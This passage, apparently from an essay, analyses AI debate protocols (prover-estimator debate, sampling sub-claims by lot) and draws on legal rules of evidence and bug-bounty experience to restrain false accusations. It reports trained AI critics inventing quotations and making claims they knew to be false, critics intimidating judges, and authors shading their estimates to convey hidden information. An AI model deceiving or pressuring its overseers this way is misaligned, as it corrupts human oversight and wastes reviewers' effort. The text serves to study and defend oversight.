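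- It can keep its story consistent. To cast 90% doubt on the conclusion, it must understate at least one sub-claim by 0.9/4 = 0.225. The author picks that one, and the critic loses 0.225 when the judge rules.

In this game, a critic that makes a vague allegation loses more than it gains, because it has to spread its doubt over particular sub-claims and the author can challenge the worst estimate.

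This protection fails when the argument is a long chain. If the bank program is correct only when all 400 lines are correct, *ρ* is 400. The critic can then cast 90% doubt on the program by giving each line a 99.775% chance of being correct. Almost no judge could say that this figure is wrong for any one line.

The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are sound, in effect ruling against the author by default. Stability protects only correct authors, and an honest critic can defeat a false claim without it. The operator therefore gets more false rejections but does not have to accept obfuscated arguments. A correct author can avoid rejection by finding a more stable argument. For software, the paper suggests using enough tests that the program probably works even if any single test is weak evidence. For mathematical sub-claims, which often depend on every step, it suggests requiring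 proofs written in the formal language Lean, which a computer can check.

The guarantee also gives little guidance on how to obtain a good critic. The proof shows that one exists whose computation is not much greater than the author's, but the procedure that constructs it requires the true answers. The bound on the critic's computation also contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about 10.7 billion for ten.

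### A first attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game, using questions with known correct answers about passages several thousand words long. The author and the critic both started as Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and the researchers also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models ruled on the final claims by majority vote. The critic learned from the Brier score at every step, and the author learned by reinforcement learning at every fifth step.

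Neither side learned much. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no lasting improvement. The author's average reward was usually negative, and its behavior hardly changed from the original model's. In one transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the author's sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the critic put every probability near 50% even though it could see the passage.

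Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models settled on degenerate strategies, either exploiting the critic's weaknesses or becoming uninformative. The results support the second description better, because the author model barely changed during training and so had not learned to exploit the critic. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, and deny that small scale alone explains it. But the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates, unreliable rulings and no direct training in how to split a claim.

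Guan and Hou also did not test obfuscated arguments, so their experiment does not show whether the protocol would stop them. They say that the results do not refute the theory. In practice, the author must first be able to split a claim sensibly, and the critic must be able to estimate probabilities. Guan and Hou propose training the critic separately until its estimates are reliable, and only then letting it compete with the author.

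### Choosing a sub-claim by lot

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 asks even less of the critic. The critic does not have to find the flaw or estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. It only has to work out how much the conclusion depends on each one:

1. The author splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. A rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, must lead from these answers to the author's conclusion.
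2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the author loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic draws one sub-claim at random, giving those that matter more a higher chance.
4. The author splits that sub-claim, and the process repeats for an agreed number of levels.
5. The judge rules on the last sub-claim. If the ruling matches the author's answer, the author wins, and otherwise the critic wins.

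The measure in step 2 is fractional block sensitivity, also written *ρ* because it equals the stability bound. To calculate it, the critic gives each sub-claim a weight so that every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is *ρ*. If the conclusion is false, a sub-claim drawn with probability proportional to its weight in this smallest sum is wrong with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

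In the earlier example of a majority vote over published papers, one random check exposes a false claim of two thirds at least a quarter of the time, so *ρ* is 4. The sensitivity rises quickly as the claimed majority shrinks:

| Share of papers said to support the claim | *ρ* | Chance that one check exposes a false majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2.25 | at least 44% |
| Two thirds | 4 | at least 25% |
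| 55% | 11 | at least 9% |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | at least 2% |

With a limit of, say, 10, the author loses at once for making the last two claims, even if they are true.

The weights matter when some pieces of evidence count for more than others. Suppose a program is acceptable if its locking is correct and at least two of three test reports are accurate. An error in the locking would overturn the conclusion by itself, so the locking gets a weight of 1. It takes two bad test reports to do the same, so each report gets a weight of 1/2. The weights add up to 2.5, so the critic picks the locking 40% of the time and each report 20% of the time. If the program is unacceptable, the critic has at least a 40% chance of picking an error, whether the locking is wrong or two of the reports are.

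A correct author with a robust argument always wins, whatever the critic does. The critic writes no accusation for the judge to believe. A false charge of excessive sensitivity also fails, because anyone can repeat the calculation. The guarantee for correct work does not depend on the random draw, so a critic that suspects a particular sub-claim can choose it directly.

In the bank program, a good split can leave the judge with six places to consider instead of 138 billion orders. Suppose only six places in the code change a balance, and the author claims that the program holds the lock at each of them. All six claims must be true, so *ρ* is 6, and the operator has to set the limit to at least 6. The critic that suspects a missing lock points to the place, and the judge sees that the lock is absent. The critic with the invented bug can point to any of the six places in the correct program,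 but the judge will find a lock there.

### The price of a random search

A wrong author is likely to escape any single run of the protocol. With *d* levels, the chance of catching the error is at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, because the critic has to pick a false sub-claim at every level. For *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64. To make a miss very unlikely, the operator repeats the game about *ρ*^*d* × log *n* times, where *n* is the size of the problem. In the example, 191 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching the author. By comparison, if each split has 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, rulings.

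Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. If every split has sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and the final questions are all different, a method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × *ρ*^*d* rulings. In the example, that is 58 rulings. For a program whose author vouches for each of 400 lines separately, *ρ* is 400 and the minimum is 360, so the protocol saves the judge little compared with reading the whole program.

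The lower bound means that no choice of questions can fix a fragile argument. The author must find a better way to split the claim, or the protocol must use something other than the judge's answers. Li and colleagues leave open whether the critic's own ability to solve the problem could help.

The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two other ways. Its guarantee holds for each question, while the older protocol's guarantee holds on average over many questions. Its critic can also use the same strategy against every author. In prover-estimator debate, the critic's winning strategy depends on the author it faces, so training has to update the critic several times for each update to the author. Nobody has reported training models on the newer protocol, so its practical advantage is unproven.

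### What the theorems assume about the judge

Both protocols end with a ruling from a judge modeled as an oracle, which always returns the right answer. An actual judge may answer wrongly under intimidation.

Small errors matter because the operator repeats the game. Suppose the judge wrongly rules against the author on 1% of true final claims, and the author loses if any one of the 191 rulings goes against it. A correct author then loses about 85% of the time. The operator can instead count adverse rulings, which should occur in 1% of runs for a correct author and at least about 2.5% for a wrong one. But if a critic can intimidate the judge into ruling against 3% of true claims, correct work will look worse than wrong work with a 2.5% rate.

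*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for checking errors in its guarantees for conversations between one person and one AI model. Anyone using the method must supply upper bounds on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. An adversarial protocol would need bounds on the same two rates, measured while a critic is trying to raise them.

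Pressure from a critic works better on some questions than on others. Reading the code settles whether the program holds a lock at line 212, regardless of any threats about liability. Judging whether a published paper is sound requires an opinion, which a confident critic can sway. Unfortunately, the protocols work best on conclusions that rest on many such opinions, because those arguments can survive a few errors. The final questions about proofs and programs are easier to settle, but these arguments are often too fragile for the protocols to accept.

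An operator can shield the judge from some of the pressure. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the critic has nothing to tell the judge, so the judge can see the final sub-claim and its evidence without any message from the critic. Similarly, prover-estimator debate already requires the author to supply the evidence for the final claim without seeing the rest of the debate.

The author still writes the sub-claims, and the judge or someone else must accept the rule that combines them. In the bank example, a person has to agree that holding the lock at all six places is enough to prevent losses. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could mislead with claims that were each true, so they let the opponent challenge what the claims implied together. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that an author in doubly-efficient debate can shade its estimates slightly and still win,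 while conveying more and more extra information over many rounds. They studied what else the judge might learn from a debate, and the verdicts in their model can still be correct.

An operator can measure the remaining risk by giving the judge final claims with known answers, some alone and others with the full exchange. If the judge makes more mistakes when it can read the exchange, the operator should withhold the exchange. If the judge is often wrong about the bare claims too, the author needs to split them further before the judge can rule on them reliably.

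## How courts restrain unfounded accusations

Courts limit what an accuser may say, require proof at set points, and sometimes penalize the accuser for a bad claim. They cannot shield a judge from the accuser's arguments, because hearing them is the judge's job. The accuser, who is in the critic's position, is the plaintiff in a civil case and the prosecutor in a criminal case. The defendant is in the author's position.

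### Stating the claim and producing some evidence

US federal courts require anyone who alleges fraud to describe it with particularity, which judges usually take to mean who said what to whom, when, and why it was false. A judge can dismiss a vague complaint early. The rule is meant to stop claims that cannot be disproved, but the evidence of fraud is often in the defendant's files, which the plaintiff normally cannot demand until the judge lets the case proceed. A review can reduce this problem by letting the critic request a particular log or test record before it has to state its objection in full.

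Courts also impose a burden of production, which requires a party to present some evidence on a point or lose that point by default, however well its lawyer argues. This blocks unsupported allegations, but it does not stop a party from inventing evidence.

Courts usually place the burden of proof on the accuser, supposedly to avoid wasting effort on baseless claims. Hay points out that this reasoning may be backwards. Suppose that proving a point costs $100 and only the side that is right can do it. If 90 of 100 objections are sound, making critics prove them costs $9,000, while making authors disprove the false ones costs $1,000. If only ten are sound, as might happen with a critic that objects to everything, the costs are reversed. Hay assumes that plaintiffs who expect a trial won't bring claims they know to be false, but the trained critics in the Qwen and DeepMind experiments made claims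 of that kind.

### When silence counts as evidence

The economic case for hearing two opposed parties starts with *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), which assumes that parties can withhold facts but cannot invent them. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, all the facts are revealed if, whatever the truth is, one party wants it known. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive judge who knows little about the subject can rule well. In a review, for example, the judge would see a failed test from the critic and a passed one from the author.

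That argument fails if a party might lack the evidence, because the judge can't tell ignorance from concealment. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, showed that the judge can still learn from silence by assigning the burden of proof well. The following example uses formulas from a later version of the model, in Kim (2016), *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test*.

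Half of all programs are sound. Each program has a test report, which is right 80% of the time. The author has a copy with probability 90% and the critic with probability 30%. Neither can forge a report, and each shows the report only if it helps their case.

If the program is sound, the judge sees no report 22% of the time:

- Neither side has a copy (0.1 × 0.7 = 7%).
- The author hides a misleading failure report, and the critic has no copy (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 12.6%).
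- The critic hides a clean report, and the author has no copy (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4%).

If the program is flawed, the same calculation gives a 58% chance of no report, mostly because the author is hiding a failure. A program with no report therefore has only a 22/(22 + 58), or 27.5%, chance of being sound. The judge should rule against the author, who probably had the report.

| If neither side shows a report, the judge rules | Sound programs accepted | Flawed programs rejected | Correct rulings |
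| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against the author | 72% | 82% | 77% |
| By coin toss | 83% | 53% | 68% |
| Against the critic | 94% | 24% | 59% |

Shin compared this with an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge investigates alone and is as well informed as the two parties are on average. In the example, such a judge would find the report 60% of the time and rule correctly in 68% of cases. Hearing the parties is more accurate if the burden of proof is on the author, and less accurate if it is on the critic.

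The burden should fall on the better-informed side, which in a review is usually the author. But the author's silence counts against the work only when the author would probably have an answer if the work were sound. A judge learns nothing from silence in reply to a vague objection, so the critic should have to make a specific allegation before the burden passes to the author.

In Kim's model, communication with the court breaks down completely if partisan experts can fabricate evidence. Kim recommends accurate verification and large penalties for fabrication.

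People also don't seem to reason about silence as Shin supposed. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000), experimental judges did not draw this inference when the decisive facts stayed hidden. Judges in the adversarial version tended to split the money at stake equally, which resembles the coin toss in the table. An operator should therefore write the burden into the judge's instructions instead of expecting the judge to work it out.

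Another reason to announce the rule is that expectations about silence can be self-fulfilling, as Demougin and Fluet (2007) show in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*. When defendants expect silence to count against them, those with good evidence produce it, so those who stay silent probably have none. If they expect to win anyway, even those with good evidence won't bother to produce it, and silence is little indication of what they have. A legal rule can settle which of these happens, and so can a judge who says during the hearing how the ruling will go unless more evidence arrives. An AI judge could do the same before the author's rebuttal: "Unless you show me where the program takes the lock, I will uphold this objection."

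### Why pay two partisans to investigate?

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two advocates may search harder than one neutral investigator employed by the court when pay can depend only on the final decision and not on effort.

Suppose a program is in testing, and the operator can release it, scrap it or keep testing. One search looks for reasons to release it and another for reasons to scrap it. Each costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. If both succeed or both fail, testing continues. A single investigator who earns a bonus if the program is released or scrapped has a 40% chance of the bonus after one search and 48% after two, because opposite findings cancel out. The bonus must therefore be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile, so the operator pays at least 6 on average for work that costs 2.

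Hiring two advocates costs much less. Each searches for evidence for one side and earns a bonus only if that side wins. This happens 24% of the time, when the advocate's own search succeeds and the other's fails. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the operator pays 2 in total on average. A single investigator who finds evidence for both sides can collect the bonus by hiding one side's evidence, whereas an advocate has no reason to help conceal the other side's findings.

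This is a real argument for rewarding a critic when the judge rejects the work. But it concerns how much evidence the parties look for, and it depends on the evidence they present being genuine. The bonus also encourages the critic to fabricate convincing evidence, not only to search for it.

Laboratory evidence on adversarial procedure is mixed. In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block and colleagues compared an adversarial procedure, in which a passive referee heard two parties who fully controlled the evidence, with one in which the referee ran the inquiry. One party deserved to lose and knew a discrediting fact. When the opponent knew nothing about that fact, the referee's own inquiry revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When the opponent had a clue to what it was, the adversarial procedure did better. A critic therefore seems most useful when it has some idea where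 to look. If it has none, the judge may do better to question the author directly.

Theoretical work doesn't clearly favour adversarial or inquisitorial courts either. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages all the evidence. The parties know more than the investigator, but the investigator is neutral, and neither system is always better. A critic can exploit a comparison of extremes. If 99 of 100 experts approve a program's design and the critic calls the one who doesn't, the judge hears one expert on each side.

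### Keeping bad evidence from the jury

Partisan experts became a serious problem for US courts in the 1980s, when many lawsuits claimed that drugs and pollutants had caused illness. The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993 set a stricter test for expert testimony. The 2000 version of the federal rule required testimony to rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The test is meant to prevent persuasion tricks, especially borrowing authority from an expert who will support anything.

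Another federal rule lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. A typical example is a gruesome photograph of an injury that neither side disputes, when the photograph proves nothing new. This rule works against intimidation, and a review could apply it to the critic's threats about liability.

Statistics on who gets excluded are weak evidence of whether the rules remove the right experts, because they don't measure how many of the excluded experts were right. Kim cites a study of criminal appeals in which trial courts had admitted 95.8% of the prosecution's experts and only 7.8% of those called by the defendants who appealed. But most of the appeals came from defendants, and a defendant whose expert was admitted had less reason to appeal. In civil cases, one study found no significant difference between the sides,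 while another found that defendants won about 50% of their motions to exclude an expert and plaintiffs about 40%.

Someone also has to read material before it can be excluded. In a jury trial, the judge can do this while the jury is out of the room. A single AI judge has no such separation, because it must read a threat before it can disregard it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* found that instructions to ignore persuasion worked unreliably. A second model could instead rewrite the objection in neutral language before the judge sees it. This would remove the tone, but any invented quotation would remain.

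### Cross-examination needs a reply

John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". It is aimed at persuasion tricks and evasive claims, since a liar has to keep a story consistent under questioning. But the questioner is also a partisan, and Wigmore warned that a lawyer could use cross-examination to make the truth look false.

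Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model how cross-examination affects accuracy. In their model, a party can hide evidence but can't forge it. The opponent then chooses questions to make the party look as if it is hiding something, and honest witnesses sometimes fail under this questioning.

In a simplified example, 100 plaintiffs each present one favourable document. Eighty have nothing to hide and deserve to win, and the other 20 are hiding a document that would defeat their case. Without cross-examination, the judge rules for all 100 and makes 20 mistakes. Now suppose the cross-examiner picks questions that 15 of the plaintiffs who are hiding something fail, along with 15 honest ones. The judge thinks a plaintiff who fails is as likely to be honest as not, and since ties go to the defendant, all 30 lose. The judge still makes 20 mistakes, ruling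 against 15 honest plaintiffs and for five who are hiding a document.

In the model, cross-examination by itself doesn't improve accuracy, because the cross-examiner gains nothing from asking more precise questions. Such questions trip up fewer honest plaintiffs and so win fewer cases. Cross-examination also makes both sides gather less evidence, since the plaintiff's evidence is less likely to win the case and the opponent can win by asking questions instead. Similarly, a critic that can win by casting doubt has less reason to look for a bug.

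Fluet and Lanzi find that the remedy is redirect examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions. Suppose this restores the judge's belief in 12 of the 15 honest plaintiffs and in 5 of the others. Three honest plaintiffs then lose and ten dishonest ones win, so the judge makes 13 mistakes instead of 20. The discouraging effect on gathering evidence remains. The benefit of redirect fits the DeepMind result that a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak, and is another reason not to let the critic speak last.

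Another option is to have a neutral examiner choose the questions. Under one proposal for US college hearings on sexual assault, the accused would submit questions to the examiner, who would ask only those most likely to clarify the case. The accused could then test a witness's account without confronting the witness.

### How strong the proof must be

In most US civil cases, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which some people put at about 95%. A higher standard gives the accused some protection against all three tricks, though neither standard targets any one of them. It doesn't help if the judge already feels certain.

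Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that if penalties are meant to influence behaviour, the standard of proof should be chosen for its effect on what people do in future, rather than based, as these standards are, on how likely it is that the accused did wrong. In the basic model, some people can commit harmful acts and others can commit harmless acts that look similar, and people act when their benefit exceeds the penalty they expect. Weaker proof requirements deter more harmful acts but also chill more harmless ones, meaning that people give them up for fear of a mistaken penalty.

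In Kaplow's illustration, a slightly lower standard raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. Each person it deters would have gained about 105 and done perhaps 300 of harm, so society gains about 195 per act. For harmless acts, the expected penalty rises from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each act given up. The change is worthwhile as long as it deters no more than about 17 harmless acts for every harmful one.

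For an operator who fines critics, the harmful act is a false objection, and the harmless act is a sound objection that looks false. Requiring stronger proof before a fine can increase the number of mistaken fines. If critics raise 100 sound objections and the operator wrongly fines 20% of them, there are 20 mistaken fines. Stronger proof might halve the error rate but encourage critics to raise 400 sound objections, resulting in 40 mistaken fines. The stricter rule would still be an improvement if the additional objections exposed serious flaws.

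Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug, differently. The authority weighs the likely benefits and harms of allowing the conduct, much as an operator does when choosing a default verdict. A review therefore needs two standards, one for holding back the program and one for penalizing the critic.

The two decisions should also use different evidence. Courts often refuse to hear about a defendant's past behaviour, and Demougin and Fluet give an economic reason. In their model, a court gives people the strongest incentive to take care by holding them liable whenever the evidence is more likely to arise from carelessness than from care. The incentive is the probability of liability after carelessness minus the probability after care, which is Youden's J and doesn't depend on past behaviour.

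Suppose 90% of a critic's past objections were false, and it now supplies a program trace of a kind that accompanies true objections three times as often as false ones. Given this record, the odds that the new objection is false are 9/3, or three to one. A judge who used the record would fine the critic despite the trace, so the critic would gain nothing by supplying one. A judge who ignored the record would fine the critic only when the trace was missing. The record is still useful for deciding what to do about the program, because it lowers the chance of a real flaw to 25%, from the 75% that the trace would give with even starting odds. The model leaves out any harm from a mistaken penalty beyond its effect on incentives, so it suits the training of a critic better than the trial of a person.

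### Making the loser pay

In most US lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers. Under a loser-pays rule, the losing side also pays the winner's. The rule targets any claim that the person making it expects to lose, whatever method of manipulation the claim relies on.

For example, a plaintiff might spend $10,000 on a suit that could win $100,000, while the defendant spends $30,000. If each side pays its own costs, suing is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 10%. If the loser pays both sides' costs, the chance must be above 40/140, or about 29%. But a plaintiff who has no money to pay the defendant's costs risks only $10,000 and gets that back after a win, so the required chance falls to 10/110, or about 9%. The loser-pays rule, which is meant to deter weak claims, therefore slightly encourages them from plaintiffs who can't pay.

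Florida applied loser-pays to medical malpractice suits from 1980 to 1985. Edward Snyder and James Hughes compared claims with and without the rule and found that plaintiffs dropped more of them under loser-pays. In the claims that remained, defendants spent more, and plaintiffs won more often at trial and received larger awards. This suggests that the rule removed weak claims, although it may also have deterred some plaintiffs with good cases who could not afford the risk. Doctors had to pay when they lost but often couldn't collect from patients when they won, and the doctors who had supported the law turned against it.

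Sanctions for baseless filings are more selective, because losing isn't enough to trigger them. Rule 11 of the US federal rules makes lawyers vouch that their claims have a reasonable basis. From 1983, judges had to impose sanctions for violations, often by making the offender pay the opponent's legal fees. This gave lawyers a reason to accuse each other of violations, and courts spent much time on those disputes. Critics also complained that the rule discouraged novel claims, particularly in civil rights cases. A 1993 amendment made sanctions optional, directed that any fine normally go to the court, and gave a party accused of a violation 21 days to withdraw the claim without penalty.

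Sending the fine to the court fits the earlier argument against paying a critic's fine to the author, who would then profit from false objections. Free withdrawal is riskier. Suppose a bluff gains the critic 1 and succeeds 30% of the time, and the critic withdraws it without loss whenever the author asks for a sanction. Bluffing is then worth 0.30 on average, compared with −0.40 if the critic loses 1 for each failed bluff. A withdrawal fee of 0.5 would reduce the average to −0.05 and still let a critic that has noticed its own mistake withdraw for less than the full loss.

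### Scotland's third verdict

Until recently, Scottish criminal juries could choose between guilty, not guilty and "not proven". Irish Legal News explains in *Scotland's 'not proven' verdict abolished* that not proven was an acquittal with the same legal effect as not guilty, so it let a jury express doubt without changing the outcome. The equivalent in a review would be to count an undecided ruling as a full win for the accused.

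Mock-jury research suggests that the label still affected decisions. In a study for the Scottish Government published in 2019, researchers staged 64 mock juries, which watched filmed trials performed by actors. Jurors held inconsistent views of what "not proven" meant. The results also suggested that removing the not proven verdict might lead more jurors to favour a guilty verdict in finely balanced cases. If so, some people who would have chosen "undecided" switch to a verdict with a different consequence when that option is removed.

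The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, which received Royal Assent on 30 October 2025, abolished the not proven verdict. According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), the change applies to new criminal trials from 1 January 2026. On the same day, the threshold for conviction rose from a simple majority of the 15 jurors to two thirds, or ten.

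The higher majority works against any increase in convictions. In *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025), the Law Society of Scotland, which represents solicitors, called the changes untested and warned of significant risks. Because the two changes took effect together, comparing conviction rates before and after 2026 will not separate their effects. An operator who removes the "undecided" option from an AI judge can avoid this problem by rerunning old cases with one change at a time.

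### Critics without money or a career

Many of these restraints work because people fear the consequences of lying. A witness who lies risks prison, and a lawyer who misleads a judge may lose that judge's trust in every later case. These threats help justify the assumption in most of the economic models that parties hide evidence but don't forge it. An AI critic faces neither threat, and the trained critics did invent quotations. A program therefore has to check each quotation against the author's work to provide the protection that courts get partly from perjury law.

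Fines also work differently because a critic in training can't go bankrupt. An operator can set a penalty larger than any fine a human plaintiff could pay, as long as it doesn't destabilize training. But once training ends, an overruled objection has no effect on the critic unless the operator uses the ruling to update it. Reputation can't replace these penalties, because updating a critic to correct it produces a different model, and the old record is only a rough guide to how the new model will behave.

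Frequent retraining also exposes the judge's mistakes much faster. In Kaplow's model, a small change in the expected penalty affects only people who were close to indifferent. In training, by contrast, any style of objection that earns slightly more reward on average can spread through everything the critic writes. If the operator bans capital letters and threats of liability, the critic may learn to raise the same doubts politely. An operator therefore has to retest its rules on fresh cases after each round of training, whereas courts can keep a rule of evidence for decades.

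## How bug bounties and challenge deposits deter false reports

In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders for finding security flaws in its software. These bug hunters are probably the human critics most like an AI critic. Many write their reports with AI, and they rarely lose more than a few points on a website for a false report.

*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes the usual bug bounty process. A researcher submits a report, reviewers decide whether it is valid, the organisation fixes any confirmed flaw, and the researcher collects a reward. The researcher acts as the critic, and the organisation is both author and judge. An invalid report earns no reward, and in the simplest schemes there is no penalty for submitting one.

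Suppose a valid report earns $500 and an AI model can write reports for $1 each. If one in 100 is accepted, the sender spends $100 to earn $500. If each report takes an hour to review, the organisation spends 100 hours. The sender may sincerely believe what the model wrote. Bad reports are common even in established schemes. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), which analyses Google's internal data, most reports to Google don't lead to a single product bug.

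### The curl project's bounty

Curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. The project began paying for reports in April 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, published running counts, and the main ones are in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) and his earlier posts. Of the first 477 reports, 73 identified vulnerabilities, 92 identified ordinary bugs, and 311 identified neither. The team dismissed most of the bad reports within minutes, but long, plausible ones took far more work to disprove.

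In 2025, the share of reports to curl that revealed a vulnerability fell from about 15% to below 5%. By July, about a fifth of the year's reports were what Stenberg calls "AI slop". Each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in twenty is valid, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability. Some members of the team had about three hours a week for curl.

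Before ending curl's bug bounty, Stenberg tried milder measures. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Reporters he banned could open new accounts. Public shaming worked to some degree. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

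Reports to curl slowed at first, then increased again, but fewer of them were invented. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April curl was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. That month the project received about ten reports a day for a stretch, and Stenberg spent most of a week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them.

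The improvement may not be due to the end of the payments, because AI tools were getting better at the same time and maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Google's experience, however, suggests that payments matter. In *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Markovic reports that Google, which was still paying, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software on 1 October 2026 because the vast majority of the automated ones were invalid. Money probably attracts bad reports, but it can't be the whole explanation, because comparable projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no such rise during 2025.

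### Proof that the flaw can be triggered

The most direct way to deter false reports is to require a demonstration. GitHub now treats a report as incomplete unless it includes a working proof of concept that shows real harm. The Ethereum Foundation, which runs a bounty for the Ethereum blockchain, discards any report without a reproducible demonstration. For most of its software, the demonstration must show the whole failure, either on a small test network or in a reproducible test of how the software updates the blockchain's records. The foundation also rejects demonstrations that start from an impossible state, such as a network with no participants to confirm transactions.

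That last rule matters because almost any program can be made to fail in a situation that never arises. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains that AI models build strange sequences of options that no real application would use. A proof of concept was once the hardest part of a report but now takes "just a prompt or two", so requiring one does much less to stop reports of trivial flaws, though it still stops reports of invented ones.

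In November 2026 a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with a way to reproduce the problem. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it described. Curl had recently raised its standard for minor vulnerabilities, which partly explains why so few were confirmed.

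Requiring strict proof can also exclude serious flaws. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, describe reports of leaked private keys that earned nothing because the reviewers wanted proof that someone could exploit the keys. Providing that proof would have required an actual attack.

### Reputation points and limits on reports

HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organisations, gives each researcher a score that starts at 100 and cannot fall below zero. The main rules in HackerOne's *Reputation* are:

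| Outcome of the report | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Valid | +7 |
| Informative: acknowledged, but earns no bounty | 0 |
| Invalid, and the researcher closes it | 0 |
| Not applicable: no valid, reproducible problem | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how large it is for that organisation. If a report either earns the smallest bounty and gains 17 points, or is marked "not applicable" and loses 5, the objection threshold is 5/22, or about 23%. This is the chance of success above which objecting gains points on average. A report with a 5% chance of success, typical of those sent to curl in 2025, loses nearly 4 points on average. People kept sending them because losing points matters little to someone who can soon open a new account.

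The two outcomes that score zero also let reporters bluff. Stenberg says that reporters argue for "informative" to avoid the penalty. A researcher can also avoid it by closing a doubtful report as soon as the reviewers ask hard questions, much as US lawyers can withdraw a baseless claim without sanction.

Limits on the number of reports work even on people who don't care about their score. An organisation can require a minimum Signal, which measures a researcher's record over the past year. Under HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, anyone below the minimum gets three trial reports, shared across all the organisations whose minimum they miss. After using them, the researcher must wait 90 days unless one of their reports proves valid. Someone who keeps sending bad reports can therefore send these organisations only about twelve a year in total. HackerOne also requires an identity check before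 anyone can submit to a paid scheme, which makes throwaway accounts harder to use.

Minimum reputation requirements place most of the burden on newcomers. The software project Node.js received more than 30 reports in a month and began requiring a HackerOne Signal score of at least 1.0, as it explains in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). At first, researchers with no record could still submit reports. By 19 February, Node.js had ended that exception and told newcomers to contact its security team by chat. A first-time reporter who finds a serious flaw now has to use this slower route.

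Code4rena, which runs security competitions, waives some proof requirements for researchers with a strong record. This saves honest experts time, but a researcher could build a good record and then use the waiver to submit a false report.

### Fees, deposits and exaggerated severity

Some bug bounty programs discourage false reports by requiring money upfront. The Ethereum Foundation requires reporters to destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency with each submission and gives no refunds. Nobody receives the money, so nobody profits from rejecting a report. The platform Cantina uses refundable deposits instead. According to Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, a researcher gets the deposit back after an honest mistake but loses it for spam, a careless AI-generated report or an exaggerated severity rating.

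Suppose the bounty is $500 and 2% of false reports are accepted, so a false report earns $10 on average. A non-refundable fee must exceed $10 to deter false reports, and honest researchers pay it too. A deposit is refunded unless the reviewers judge the report to be spam. If they recognise 60% of false reports as spam, the deposit must exceed $10/0.6, or about $17. If they also mistake 5% of honest errors for spam, an honest researcher who is right half the time loses only about 40 cents per report on average. But the refund rule requires the reviewers to tell a bluff from an honest error, and the two bank critics' reports would look identical.

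Curl decided not to charge a fee for submitting reports. Stenberg expected international payments and refunds to create more work, and thought a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

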